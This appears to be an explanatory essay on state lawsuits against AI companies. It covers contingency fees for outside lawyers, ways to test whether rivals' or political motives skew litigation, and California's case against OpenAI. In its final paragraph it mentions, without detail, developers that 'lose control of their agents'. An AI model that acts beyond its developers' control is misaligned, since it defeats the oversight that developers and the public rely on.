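Some states restrict contingency fees. California's supreme court ruled in 2010, in the lead paint litigation, that local governments could hire lawyers on contingency if government lawyers kept control of the case, including any settlement. Florida caps the total fee at $50 million, whereas a firm charging 20% of a $1 billion recovery would otherwise earn $200 million. A cap reduces the lawyers' share, but they still earn nothing extra for securing an inspector or a safer test environment. States could instead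 pay outside firms by the hour out of the recovery. That would remove most of the bias toward money, but few firms would risk losing and going unpaid without a higher rate.

### Signs that motives distort outcomes

The AI cases are too few and too recent to show a pattern. Researchers could test whether rivals abuse the courts by comparing their suits with similar claims by other plaintiffs. If judges dismissed the rivals' suits much more often, or the rivals regularly dropped strong claims after getting a private benefit, that would be good evidence of abuse.

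The best way to test the effect of lawyers' fees would be to compare settlements of similar size over similar conduct, some negotiated by state employees and others by law firms paid a percentage. If the firms' settlements led to fewer changes in conduct, that would support the critics. Texas's settlement with Google fits the critics' account, but the states' settlement with Meta doesn't.

Testing for political motives requires counting incidents as well as lawsuits. If OpenAI had 60% of the serious known incidents and faced 60% of the state suits, there would be no sign of bias. If it faced 95% of the suits, the states would need to explain the gap, though OpenAI's size and the publicity around Hugging Face could account for part of it.

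States have also sued or investigated other AI companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, Texas has investigated Meta's chatbots, and Bonta has investigated xAI. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out will look weak if Bonta sues other developers that lose control of their agents in the same way, but much stronger if he learns of similar failures at other developers and does nothing, especially if those developers are donors to his party's committee.
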